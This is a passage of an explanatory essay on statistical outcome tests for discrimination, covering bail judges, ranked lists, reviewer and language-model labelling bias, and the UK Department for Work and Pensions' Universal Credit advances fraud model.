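A large platform could label a few hundred posts in a day, but a small language community might not produce 410 posts with scores near the cut-off in a month. The auditor could widen the window or combine several months, but combining months is risky if a war or a new version of the model has changed what a score means. These calculations also assume the reviewers' labels are right.

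### How economists find marginal cases without scores

Researchers who study human decision-makers have to identify marginal cases indirectly. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) did so for bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia, who decide whether defendants go free before trial. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others.

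Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 Black defendants, and police later rearrest 18 of those 60. A more lenient judge, who sees similar defendants, releases 65 of every 100, and police rearrest 20. The five extra releases account for the two extra rearrests, so the rearrest rate at the margin is 40%, compared with about 30% among all the defendants released. This calculation assumes that the judges agree on who is riskier, so that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would.

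Release is a favourable decision, so, as with loans, a lower rate of bad outcomes at the margin indicates a stricter standard. Arnold and colleagues found that marginal white defendants were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than marginal Black defendants, which indicates discrimination against Black defendants. When they compared averages instead, the results suggested, if anything, discrimination against white defendants. They also applied the tests of Knowles and colleagues and of Anwar and Fang to the same data and found no bias.

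"Racial Bias in Bail Decisions" attributes the gap mainly to judges' exaggerated beliefs about the danger of releasing Black defendants. Black and white judges both showed the bias, which doesn't fit most theories of racial hostility. The bias was strongest among the least experienced part-time judges.

### The dispute over what the test detects

Canay and colleagues' warning about hidden considerations applies even when researchers can identify the marginal cases exactly. Suppose a judge thinks jail does more harm to people with jobs, and so releases employed defendants with a misconduct risk of up to 40% and unemployed defendants with a risk of up to 20%, regardless of race. If three-quarters of the marginal white defendants have jobs but only one-quarter of the marginal Black defendants do, the misconduct rates at the margin are 35% for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants. The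 test indicates discrimination against Black defendants, although the judge treats Black and white defendants alike when they have the same risk and job status.

Canay and colleagues prove that if the cut-off can vary within a race for reasons the researcher can't see, the test can indicate bias where there is none, miss real bias, or indicate bias against the wrong group. They think a fixed cut-off for each race is a demanding assumption for bail, because it means a judge can't make allowances for a defendant's family, job or disability unless the researcher also has that information.

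Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) responded with a correction that tightened their definition of bias. They call a judge racially biased if accurate statistical discrimination alone cannot explain the judge's decisions. Canay and colleagues accept that this restores the test's logic, but object that the test compares marginal white and Black defendants who may differ in other ways, whereas Becker's theory concerned people who were otherwise the same.

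Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends a similar definition. Hull's unbiased judge ranks defendants by an accurate prediction of misconduct and applies one threshold to everyone. The prediction may use race and need not use all the available information. If misconduct rates differ at the margin, the judge must have departed from this standard. The judge may have set different thresholds by race, believed a false stereotype, or pursued some goal other than preventing misconduct, and the test alone can't show which.

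The judge who favours people with jobs therefore fails Hull's test, which is reasonable if judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. If they may also consider the harm that jail does, the same gap may not be discriminatory. The disagreement is more about fairness than statistics: whether a judge should give the same treatment to people with the same risk, or to people who are the same in every respect except race.

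Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021), in *Outcome Tests for Policies*, raise a different problem, which arises when a decision-maker announces a rule in advance, knowing that people will adjust their behaviour to it. A fair decision-maker may then want different standards of evidence for different groups at the margin, because the threshold affects how many people break the rules as well as which violations get caught.

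The cost formula for thresholds can be extended to show why. As before, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs c. Suppose that flagging one more post in a group also discourages other violations, and that this benefit is worth b. Flagging is worthwhile when

cp + b > 1 − p, which rearranges to p > (1 − b)/(1 + c).

If c is 0.25 and nobody responds to the rule, the best threshold is 80%. If one group responds enough to make b equal to 0.25, its best threshold is 60%, even though the decision-maker cares equally about mistakes in both groups. The benefit can also be negative. If the extra flags mostly hit harmless posts, obeying the rules protects people less from being flagged, so they have less reason to obey.

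Lee and colleagues derive a corrected test, but it requires each group's false positive and miss rates, as well as an estimate of how the group's behaviour changes with the threshold. They acknowledge that this change in behaviour would be hard to estimate. The correction is unnecessary if people's behaviour is fixed, or if the decision-maker, like the officers in Knowles and colleagues' model, reacts to each case as it comes instead of committing to a rule.

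### Which objections apply to an algorithm

A tester who has the scores does not need to compare lenient and strict judges, or to assume that they rank people in the same order. Hull shows that when an algorithm decides by comparing a score with a cut-off, the marginal outcome test is the same as checking whether the scores are equally well calibrated for both groups at the cut-off.

Canay and colleagues' objection is easier to deal with here, but it still applies. If a platform flags posts with large audiences at a lower score, the auditor can read that rule and test the two kinds of post separately. But a single cut-off can still correspond to different probabilities of a violation for different kinds of post. Suppose the cut-off is 0.80 and, among posts with that score, 60% of short posts and 80% of long posts break the rules, whichever group they come from. If short posts make up one-quarter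 of group A's posts at the cut-off and three-quarters of group B's, then 75% of A's posts at the cut-off break the rules, compared with 65% of B's.

This isn't bias against group B under Canay and colleagues' definition, because the system treats short posts from both groups alike. It still violates Bakalar and colleagues' principle that implied thresholds should be equal for equally harmful mistakes. That principle seems more useful for moderation, because a judge may have a good reason to treat employed defendants differently, but a model that overestimates the risk of short posts is wrong. Splitting the labelled sample by length would reveal the cause, and recalibrating the scores for short posts would close the gap without using group membership.

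The fitted line can also show whether the model ranks posts accurately near the cut-off. Hull points out that if a judge ranks people accurately, the misconduct rate at the margin should rise as the judge releases more of them. Likewise, posts that a flagging model scores higher should break the rules more often. If the slope β₁ is close to zero for one group, the model is not ranking that group's posts by risk near the cut-off, and moving the cut-off slightly would change the number of flags without making them more accurate.

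Lee and colleagues' objection is, if anything, stronger for algorithms, because a fixed cut-off is clearly a rule chosen in advance. But the objection matters only if people know roughly what the rule is and respond to it, and few Instagram users or benefit claimants can do that. An operator who defends unequal thresholds as a deterrent should have to show that people in the group with the lower threshold respond more.

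### A test for ranked lists

Some systems rank cases instead of applying a cut-off. A platform might send posts to reviewers in order of estimated risk, or an agency might investigate the highest-scoring claims until its staff run out of time. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) presents a test for such lists that requires only each case's rank, group and outcome.

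If a ranker's only aim is to put the best candidates first, a candidate should on average do at least as well as the one ranked immediately below. This should hold when a woman is ranked just above a man, and also when a man is ranked just above a woman. In symbols, the test checks whether

E[Y_k − Y_(k+1) | groups of the two candidates] ≥ 0

where Y_k is the outcome of the candidate in position k. If men ranked just below women do better than those women, the ranker could improve the list by swapping them.

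The condition is an inequality because the higher-ranked candidate may really be better. A slightly biased ranker can therefore pass. Roth and colleagues prove that no test could do better with the same data, because if a list meets all these conditions, some set of information would make the ranking unbiased. Long lists reduce the problem, because neighbouring candidates tend to be more alike.

Roth and colleagues tried the test on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about jobs. It scored members by how likely they were to apply and to attract a recruiter's attention, and it notified those above a threshold. The researchers turned the scores for about 193,000 jobs into ranked lists of up to 11 members each. The lists included only notified members, because the researchers had no outcomes for the others.

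When a woman ranked just above a man, the man had the better outcome on average at all ten positions compared, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. Men also did better when they ranked just above women. The algorithm was therefore underestimating men. Comparing men and women with the same score confirmed this, since the men had better outcomes. A notification is a benefit, so at any cut-off a man had to be a stronger candidate than a woman to receive one. LinkedIn has since retired that version of the algorithm.

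The two methods agree, which suggests that outsiders could use the ranked-list test when a company won't release its scores. In a moderation queue, they would check whether group B's posts turn out to be violations less often than the group A posts ranked just below them. If so, that would mean the model was moving group B's posts up the queue on weaker evidence.

An auditor who has the scores can run a more sensitive test. Korevaar and colleagues match items from different groups that appear in the same list with almost the same score. Because the scores nearly match, the groups' average outcomes across these pairs should be equal. In the MovieLens dataset of film ratings, viewers gave documentaries 0.28 stars more on average than other films with almost the same score, which means the model scored documentaries too low. Raising the documentaries' scores removed almost all of the gap, and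 lowering them widened it to 0.51 stars.

Calibrating the scores separately for each genre reduced the documentary gap to 0.07 stars. A score can be right on average across all viewers and still be wrong for viewers whose lists contain both documentaries and close competitors. Comparing items within a list matters for a review queue, where posts compete for attention. If the system instead compares each post with a fixed cut-off, the appropriate check is calibration at that cut-off.

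### When the model ignores useful information

All these tests take the model's information as given. Suppose the threshold is 30% and group B has 200 posts at 40% risk. The scores are calibrated, so prevalence at the threshold is 30% in both groups and the platform passes the test. But the model does not use a feature that would split these posts into 100 at 75% risk and 100 at 5%. The feature might be whether the author and the target follow each other, which would help tell banter from abuse.

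| | Flags | Hits | Wrongful flags | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the feature | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0 |
| Model uses the feature | 100 | 75 | 25 | 5 |

Because the platform ignores the feature, it flags 100 posts, 95 of which are harmless. Using the feature would prevent those 95 wrongful flags but miss five violations. A 30% threshold implies that the platform considers a miss about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful flag, so it would be much better off by its own standards if it used the feature.

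Redlining, the refusal of loans to whole minority neighbourhoods, worked similarly, because lenders turned away people who would have repaid along with those who would not. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a lender could do this deliberately with calibrated risk scores. If it scored applicants only by neighbourhood, the scores could match each area's average default rate, and the lender could apply the same threshold to everyone.

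Under Hull's definition, a judge who overlooks information is not racially biased if the judge's predictions are accurate given the information the judge does use. Hull considers this appropriate because people differ in how well they read a case, and a lack of skill is not racial bias. That is a reasonable standard for a judge who has a few minutes for each hearing. It is less convincing for a company that chooses which features its model uses and can test the effect of adding another.

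*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses a broader measure. It compares release rates for white and Black defendants who have the same potential for misconduct, whatever the judge knew about them. By this measure, unequal treatment accounts for about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates in New York City. A 2020 version of the paper attributes this partly to judges having less precise signals of risk for Black defendants, which is the same kind of problem that group B faces. Another 2020 version concludes that outcome tests therefore miss an important source of discrimination and can't rule out every violation of US anti-discrimination law.

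The 2020 versions attribute the two-thirds to "racial discrimination", while the 2022 version attributes it to "disparate impact", a legal term for practices that put a group at a disadvantage whatever the motive. "Disparate impact" fits group B's situation better if nobody at the platform knew about the feature. The broader measure is a poor target for setting thresholds. It compares people by how their cases turn out, as false positive rates do, and Hull notes that equalising it generally requires some bias at the margin. It is more useful as a sign that the model may lack information about one group.

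Whether ignoring the feature counts as discrimination should depend on why the platform ignores it. A platform that leaves it out to keep flagging group B is discriminating, even though it passes the test. If getting the feature would require reading private messages, the platform may have a good reason to do without it. The hardest case is a platform that never looked for the feature. Its fault is closer to negligence than to hostility, but not having looked is a weaker excuse if the platform has put much more effort into reducing mistakes for group A, or if it still ignores the feature after someone points out the problem.

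Bakalar and colleagues say that changing a model's training objective can't fix unfairness caused by missing features, too little training data or badly measured inputs. They recommend investigating the cause instead of forcing the model to satisfy a fairness formula. An auditor could start by having reviewers label a random sample of all flagged posts, not only those near the cut-off, and then train a second model on these labels with features that the first one lacks. If the second model scores many of group B's flagged posts below the threshold but few of group A's, the missing information is causing wrongful flags mainly in group B.

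## When reviewers' judgements decide what counts as a hit

All these tests require knowing which flagged cases were really violations. A police search settles that fairly well, because officers either find drugs in the car or don't. But a person or, increasingly, another model has to judge whether a post is hate speech or whether a claimant hid income on purpose. If reviewers make more mistakes about one group, those mistakes distort that group's hit rate.

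### How labelling errors change a hit rate

Let h be a group's true hit rate, s the share of its flagged violations that reviewers confirm, and f the share of its flagged but harmless cases that they wrongly confirm. Then

observed hit rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

Suppose the true hit rates are 80% for group A and 60% for group B, which would usually suggest a lower threshold for group B. Reviewers confirm 95% of violations in each group. They also wrongly confirm 5% of group A's harmless posts and 50% of group B's, perhaps because they mistake group B's jokes for abuse.

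- Group A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%
- Group B: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 77%

The 20-point gap has disappeared. A wrongful confirmation rate of 50% is less extreme than it may sound, because it applies only to harmless posts that the model has already flagged. If the model learned from the same reviewers' labels, those are the posts the reviewers are most likely to get wrong.

Other errors can shrink a real gap or create a false one.

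| True hit rates (A, B) | Violations confirmed (A, B) | Harmless cases wrongly confirmed (A, B) | Observed hit rates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60% | 95%, 95% | 5%, 50% | 77%, 77% |
| 80%, 60% | 95%, 95% | 50%, 50% | 86%, 77% |
| 60%, 60% | 95%, 95% | 5%, 50% | 59%, 77% |
| 80%, 80% | 95%, 70% | 5%, 5% | 77%, 57% |

In the second row, reviewers are equally careless about both groups, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to nine but doesn't reverse it. In the third, the true hit rates are equal, but reviewers are harsher towards group B, so the system seems to flag group A at a lower threshold. In the last row, reviewers overlook some of group B's violations, perhaps because they don't recognise its insults, so the system seems to flag group B on weaker evidence even though it doesn't.

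An auditor who knows the error rates can undo the damage by rearranging the formula:

h = (observed hit rate − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It recovers the true rates of 80% and 60% in the first example, but only if the auditor uses separate error rates for each group. An auditor who measured the reviewers' errors on group A's posts and applied those error rates to both groups would get 80% for both.

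Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this shortcut by comparing two models' accuracy on biology questions, with other language models marking the answers. The judges were much worse at marking one model's answers than the other's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. The correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close, because it divides by the difference between them. A one-point error in the observed hit rate becomes 1.1 points for group A and 2.2 for group B.

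### Evidence that labels differ by group

Early evidence came from tweets in African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that tweets in this dialect were more likely to carry labels such as "offensive" or "abusive" in two widely used crowdworker-labelled sets. A classifier trained on one of the sets wrongly labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

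Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment to see whether the labels depended on what the workers knew. When workers saw only the text, they said that 43% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33% among workers who also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that whether a tweet counts as a hit can depend on what reviewers are shown with it. It doesn't establish which labels were right, because three-quarters of the workers were white and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

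According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2022 study found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Reviewers like these would inflate the hit rate for posts in African American English and deflate it for anti-Black posts.

Reviewers can also agree on how toxic a comment is but disagree about whether to remove it. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), participants judged identical comments. Asian participants wanted a comment removed 39% of the time, Black participants 35% and Hispanic participants 33%, all more often than white participants. Women wanted comments removed more often than men did. Yet Asian participants did not rate the comments as more toxic than white participants did, nor did women rate them as more toxic than men did. A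 platform that changes who reviews its flags may therefore change its hit rates without changing the model.

Using language models as reviewers doesn't solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models pairs of messages with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English. Eighteen of the models rated the vernacular versions as toxic more often, with an average gap of nine percentage points across all 19, and every model rated them as angry more often. The study used only 20 pairs, and the researcher wrote the vernacular versions by applying a list of dialect features, so the gap in real posts could be larger or smaller. But the models came from nine organisations, which suggests that a second model from another company would not be an independent check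 on the first.

Models do especially badly with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and the older Perspective classifier on 300 posts labelled by members of the targeted communities. The systems' agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For a slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system did worse than chance.

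One of them, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use and almost every hateful one. If it reviewed another model's flags on posts like these, the measured hit rate would be nearly 100% whatever the true rate was. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, so it is partly unsuited to this task, but a platform looking for a cheap reviewer could still choose it.

Better instructions help some models, but they can also weaken detection of real violations. When Chance and Chang told the model ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 13 percentage points for reclaimed uses, but also by six points for hateful ones. In the formula's terms, the instruction lowers f but may also lower s.

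### How a flag influences the reviewer

Reviewers often know that a model has flagged the case they are reviewing. If the flag makes them more likely to confirm a violation, the hit rate partly reflects the flag's influence on their judgement.

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, measured how flags affect moderation on Wikipedia. A model called ORES scores each edit for how likely it is to damage an article, and volunteers can turn on a display that marks edits above certain scores as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. Edits just above and just below one of these thresholds are almost the same apart from the flag, so the flag probably causes any sudden jump there in how often moderators revert (undo) edits. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

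The study examined edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold in 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. On English Wikipedia, the estimated share of edits reverted within 48 hours jumped from about 6% to 17% at the "maybe" threshold, from 25% to 47% at "likely" and from 73% to 80% at "very likely". Bots revert some edits automatically at the highest threshold, so the estimate there is less reliable.

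The size of the jump depended on who had made the edit.

| Flag | Editor | Reverts just below the threshold | Reverts just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
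| Maybe damaging | Registered, with profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Moderators already watched unregistered editors closely, and the flag mostly drew attention to edits by registered ones. At the "likely" threshold, the flag cut the difference in revert rates between the two groups from 18 percentage points to about six. But among registered editors, the "maybe" flag widened the difference in revert rates between those without a profile page, who tend to be newcomers, and those with one. An auditor who counted reverts as hits would get very different comparisons depending on whether moderators had seen a flag.

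These jumps don't prove that flags change anyone's mind about an edit. Many unflagged edits probably survive because nobody looks at them, so part of the effect must come from flags drawing attention to edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also checked how often a third editor undid a revert, a sign that the original edit had been fine. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone fell slightly at the "likely" threshold, from 3.1% to 2.8%. It should have risen if the flags had mainly led moderators to revert good edits, although the third editors may have seen the flags too.

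Experiments where everyone reads the same material can better separate persuasion from attention. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and changed which labels they chose. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade the model, its measured performance rose significantly. A hit rate could rise in the same way if reviewers see the flags.

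The effect can be large even for a single reviewer. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), one person checked the same 60 AI-generated video adverts twice, two weeks apart, for errors in how they showed the product. The reviewer marked the product as wrongly shown in 57% of scenes when the AI's findings were on screen and in 19% when they were hidden.

Some of those extra marks were probably correct. The defects were subtle, and the reviewer's attention seems to have faded without the AI's findings. The share of scenes marked fell from 25% in the first 20 adverts to 12% in the last 20. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how many of the extra marks were right. Hiding a flag may therefore replace false confirmations with missed violations, unless reviewers have enough time and work in short sessions.

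Reviewers also vary in how much they trust a model. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators with a favourable view of AI left more of a model's mistakes uncorrected, while sceptics changed more labels, including some that were right. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. If different teams review different languages, a gap in hit rates could partly reflect differences in how much the teams trust the model.

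### Measuring the reviewers' own threshold

Human labellers also have thresholds, although they don't record a score. Bakalar and colleagues estimate these thresholds by comparing labellers' decisions with those of an expert in the written policy. Easy posts would distort a direct comparison of labellers' error rates, as they would for models.

The method uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. A labeller who reads a post forms a sense of how bad it is, called the signal, and reports a violation if the signal exceeds a threshold t. The signals follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier model of risk distributions. The curve for harmless posts is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for violations is centred on d′, which measures how separable the two groups are.

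If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the labeller's two error rates are

- harmless posts wrongly confirmed = 1 − Φ(t)
- violations missed = Φ(t − d′)

The expert's labels reveal both error rates, and an auditor can then solve for t and d′:

- t = Φ⁻¹(1 − share of harmless posts wrongly confirmed)
- d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(share of violations missed)

The threshold t is on an arbitrary scale, so the last step converts it into a probability. If φ is the share of reviewed posts that really are violations, Bayes' rule gives

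implied threshold = 1/(1 + c), where c = [(1 − φ)/φ] × exp(−td′ + d′²/2)

Here c is the cost ratio from the earlier threshold formula.

The table applies this to the example where both observed hit rates were 77%. Because the reviewers see only flagged posts, φ is each group's true hit rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewed posts that are violations (φ) | 80% | 60% |
| Harmless posts wrongly confirmed | 5% | 50% |
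| Violations missed | 5% | 5% |
| Threshold on the signal (t) | 1.64 | 0 |
| Separation (d′) | 3.29 | 1.64 |
| Cost ratio (c) | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| Implied threshold | 80% | 28% |

The labellers confirm a violation by a member of group B when it is only 28% likely, compared with 80% for group A. Group B's posts are also harder for them to judge, with a d′ half as large as group A's.

Here too, equal error rates would not have meant equal standards. If labellers had wrongly confirmed 5% of harmless posts and missed 5% of violations in both groups, their implied thresholds would have been 80% for group A and 60% for group B. A post with the same borderline signal is less likely to be a violation in a group where fewer of the reviewed posts are violations, so a labeller applying one standard of proof to both groups would have to take that difference into account.

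The method works badly if the signals don't follow two bell curves. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of posts that fall into three types: obvious violations, obviously harmless posts and ambiguous ones. The estimated threshold would then be wrong.

A low d′ is also hard to interpret. The posts may be difficult for anyone to judge, or the labellers may be careless with one group's posts. That carelessness could be a form of bias, yet it might leave the balance between the two kinds of error unchanged. Above all, the method treats the expert's answer as the truth, so the auditor will miss any mistakes the expert shares with the labellers.

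### How well the safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is to hide the flag and the score from reviewers. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions used blind review when it tested its fraud model for benefit advances. Blinding matters in fraud cases partly because an investigator who knows that the model flagged a claim may examine it more closely and find errors that they would have missed in another claim.

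Hiding the model's flag from reviewers prevents it from influencing them, but dialect still can, because it is visible in the text. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, workers who knew less about the author judged posts more harshly. Reviewers should therefore see context that helps them understand a post, such as the surrounding conversation, but not whether the model flagged it.

Hiding the flag achieves little if every case in the queue was flagged, because reviewers will soon work that out. The queue therefore also needs cases that the system passed. A random sample of these also shows how many violations the model misses. But when violations are rare, most randomly chosen posts are easy to tell apart from flagged ones. In Tonneau and colleagues' English sample, only about two tweets in 1,000 were hateful, and reviewers could probably guess that the model hadn't flagged most of the rest.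 An auditor could add posts that scored just below the cut-off, which look more like flagged ones and are needed anyway to estimate the prevalence at the threshold. These extra posts should not count towards the hit rate.

Neither safeguard helps if reviewers misunderstand a group's language. In that case, the auditor needs people who know the language well to relabel a random sample of each group's flagged posts. The most reliable way to use the new labels is to calculate each group's hit rate directly from them and compare the results, which avoids borrowing error rates from another group or an earlier month. With 250 relabelled posts from group B, the estimate of its 60% hit rate would have a margin of error of about six points, which is small enough to reveal a 20-point gap.

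Even reviewers with relevant expertise can disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the community labels that Chance and Chang later used. For each slur, six to nine members of a community that had reclaimed it labelled the posts. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.06 for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, 0.15 for one reclaimed by LGBTQ people and 0.21 for one reclaimed by women. Interviews suggested that people's own experiences with the words explained some of the disagreement.

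The annotators came from networks of AI researchers and knew little about who had written each post, so better context might produce more agreement. Even so, these scores weaken the evidence against the models, since no system could closely match a majority vote among people who hardly agree with each other. They also cast doubt on whether hiring a few members of a community will settle what counts as a hit. For posts like these, an auditor should report how the experts' votes split and check whether the gap in hit rates remains under both a strict and a lenient reading of the rule. If it doesn't, the disagreement is about the policy, and relabelling more posts won't resolve it.

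### Why successful appeals are a poor substitute

Relabelling costs money, whereas appeals routinely produce second opinions. Successful appeals include only the mistakes that somebody contested, so they are not a full count of wrongful flags.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and 200 of the removals in group A and 400 in group B are mistakes. Half of the members of group A whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only a fifth of those in group B do, perhaps because the form isn't in their language or they expect to lose. Of the people whose posts did break the rules, 5% appeal. The platform accepts 90% of the justified appeals and none of the others.

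| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 200 | 400 |
| Justified appeals | 100 | 80 |
| Unjustified appeals | 40 | 30 |
| Successful appeals | 90 | 72 |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 9% | 7% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 64% | 65% |

Group B has twice as many wrongful removals as group A but fewer successful appeals. Platforms tend to publish the reversal rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed, and this rate is almost the same for both groups. If the people who decide appeals also misread group B's posts and accept only half of its justified appeals, its reversal rate falls to 36%, and the platform seems to treat group B more accurately than group A.

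The design of the appeals process can cause such differences. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a system on Reddit that made users answer a questionnaire before a moderator would consider their appeal. Moderators reviewed only 30% of the appeals. The paper notes that people whose first language was not English may have found the questions harder and given up more often.

A platform could correct for unequal appeal rates if it knew what share of wrongly treated people in each group had appealed. To find out, it would have to review a random sample of the removals that nobody contested. Combining those results with the results of the appealed cases, in the right proportions, would give each group's hit rate.

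## The test applied to the UK's benefit-advance fraud model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment and repay it later. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), compares both flag rates and hit rates across groups, so outsiders can apply the tests to the model.

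### How the model selects requests

The Department for Work and Pensions has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The model is trained on the outcomes of past requests for advances and gives each new request a score. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 entry in the government's register of algorithms, describes the score as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. If the score is above a cut-off, the department holds back the money while a caseworker reviews the request, and the claimant has to find more evidence. The caseworker then approves or refuses the advance.

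Caseworkers don't see a request's score and aren't told that the model flagged it. Their queue also includes a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, which serves as a control group. The department therefore uses both main safeguards against a flag influencing the reviewer.

The department also uses the control group to measure the model's performance. It combines the group with a random sample of high-risk requests, and found that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in the combined sample. According to the assessment, the two parts are combined "in equal proportions". This presumably means that the department takes the same small share of high-risk and low-risk requests, so that the sample represents all requests. If each part made up half of the sample, the ratio could not exceed 2, even if every low-risk request was honest.

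### Flag rates and hit rates by group

The assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025, with at most one per claimant. Its "risking disparity" is the benchmark test, which compares the share of each group's requests that the model flagged. Its "outcome disparity" is the hit-rate test, which compares the share of each group's flagged requests that were refused. The department published only the ratios of each group's rates to those of a comparison group, not the rates themselves. The last column of the table applies Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test, which indicates a double standard only when a group has both a higher flag rate and a lower hit rate.

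| Group | Compared with | Relative flag rate | Relative hit rate | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Inconclusive |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Inconclusive |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Lower standard for ages 45–54 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Lower standard for ages 55–65 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Lower standard for ages 66 and over |
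| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 (not significant) | Inconclusive |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Inconclusive |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Inconclusive |

The test indicates that the model flagged people over 45 on weaker evidence than people aged 35 to 44. The result for people aged 66 and over is the most extreme but is based on only 0.1% of the requests.

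The two youngest groups had more flags and more hits, which could mean that their requests were riskier and faced the same standard as everyone else's. Couples and people who reported an illness had fewer of both, which could mean that their requests were less risky. Non-UK nationals had far more flags, but their hit rate was too close to that of UK nationals for the test to give a clear answer.

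Dividing one ratio by another shows that the model flagged people aged 55 to 65 more often than every younger group, with a lower hit rate each time. The result for ages 45 to 54 also holds against ages 25 to 34, but it is inconclusive against ages 16 to 24 because the model flagged that group even more often.

The department calls a ratio "notable" only if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25, so the 0.86 for ages 45 to 54 isn't notable, although it is statistically significant. This rule is risky for hit rates because a small gap in hit rates can accompany a large gap in thresholds, as in the threshold test's results for North Carolina.

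The department could test only age among the nine characteristics protected by UK equality law. Too few of the people whose requests it flagged had answered its optional questions about the others, which include race, sex and disability. The department warns against treating nationality, couple status or reported illness as stand-ins for these characteristics.

### What the ratios reveal about the actual rates

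A flag rate can't exceed 100%, so if the model flagged people aged 66 or older 49 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, it flagged at most 2% of requests from the younger group. The overall flag rate would therefore be no more than about 4%, whatever the mix of ages.

Most of these flags were probably wrong. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official to a parliamentary committee, reports that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, or roughly 2,300 a year. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model scores almost a million requests a year. If the model flagged 4% of those, about 6% of its flags were correct, and the hit rate was higher if it flagged fewer.

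The department's estimate of total losses suggests an upper limit on the hit rate. Fraud and error accounted for at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in advances in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If a similar share of all requests was fraudulent, flags that were 2.9 times as accurate as random selection had a hit rate of at most 22%. This limit is rough because it assumes that the share of money lost matches the share of requests that were fraudulent, and because the department infers its loss estimate from wider fraud statistics.

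### How one model can apply several standards

The department has published nothing to suggest that it sets different cut-offs by age. If it uses a single cut-off, the most likely explanation is miscalibration, meaning the scores overstate the risk of older people's requests.

A hypothetical calculation illustrates the size of the gap. Suppose the model flags 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, and 15% of those flags are correct, which is 2.9 times that group's base rate. Under the published ratios, people aged 55 to 65 would then have a flag rate of 5.6% and a hit rate of 8.7%. If the signals follow bell curves and the model separates fraudulent from honest requests equally well in both groups, the implied thresholds are about 13% for the younger group and 7% for the older one.

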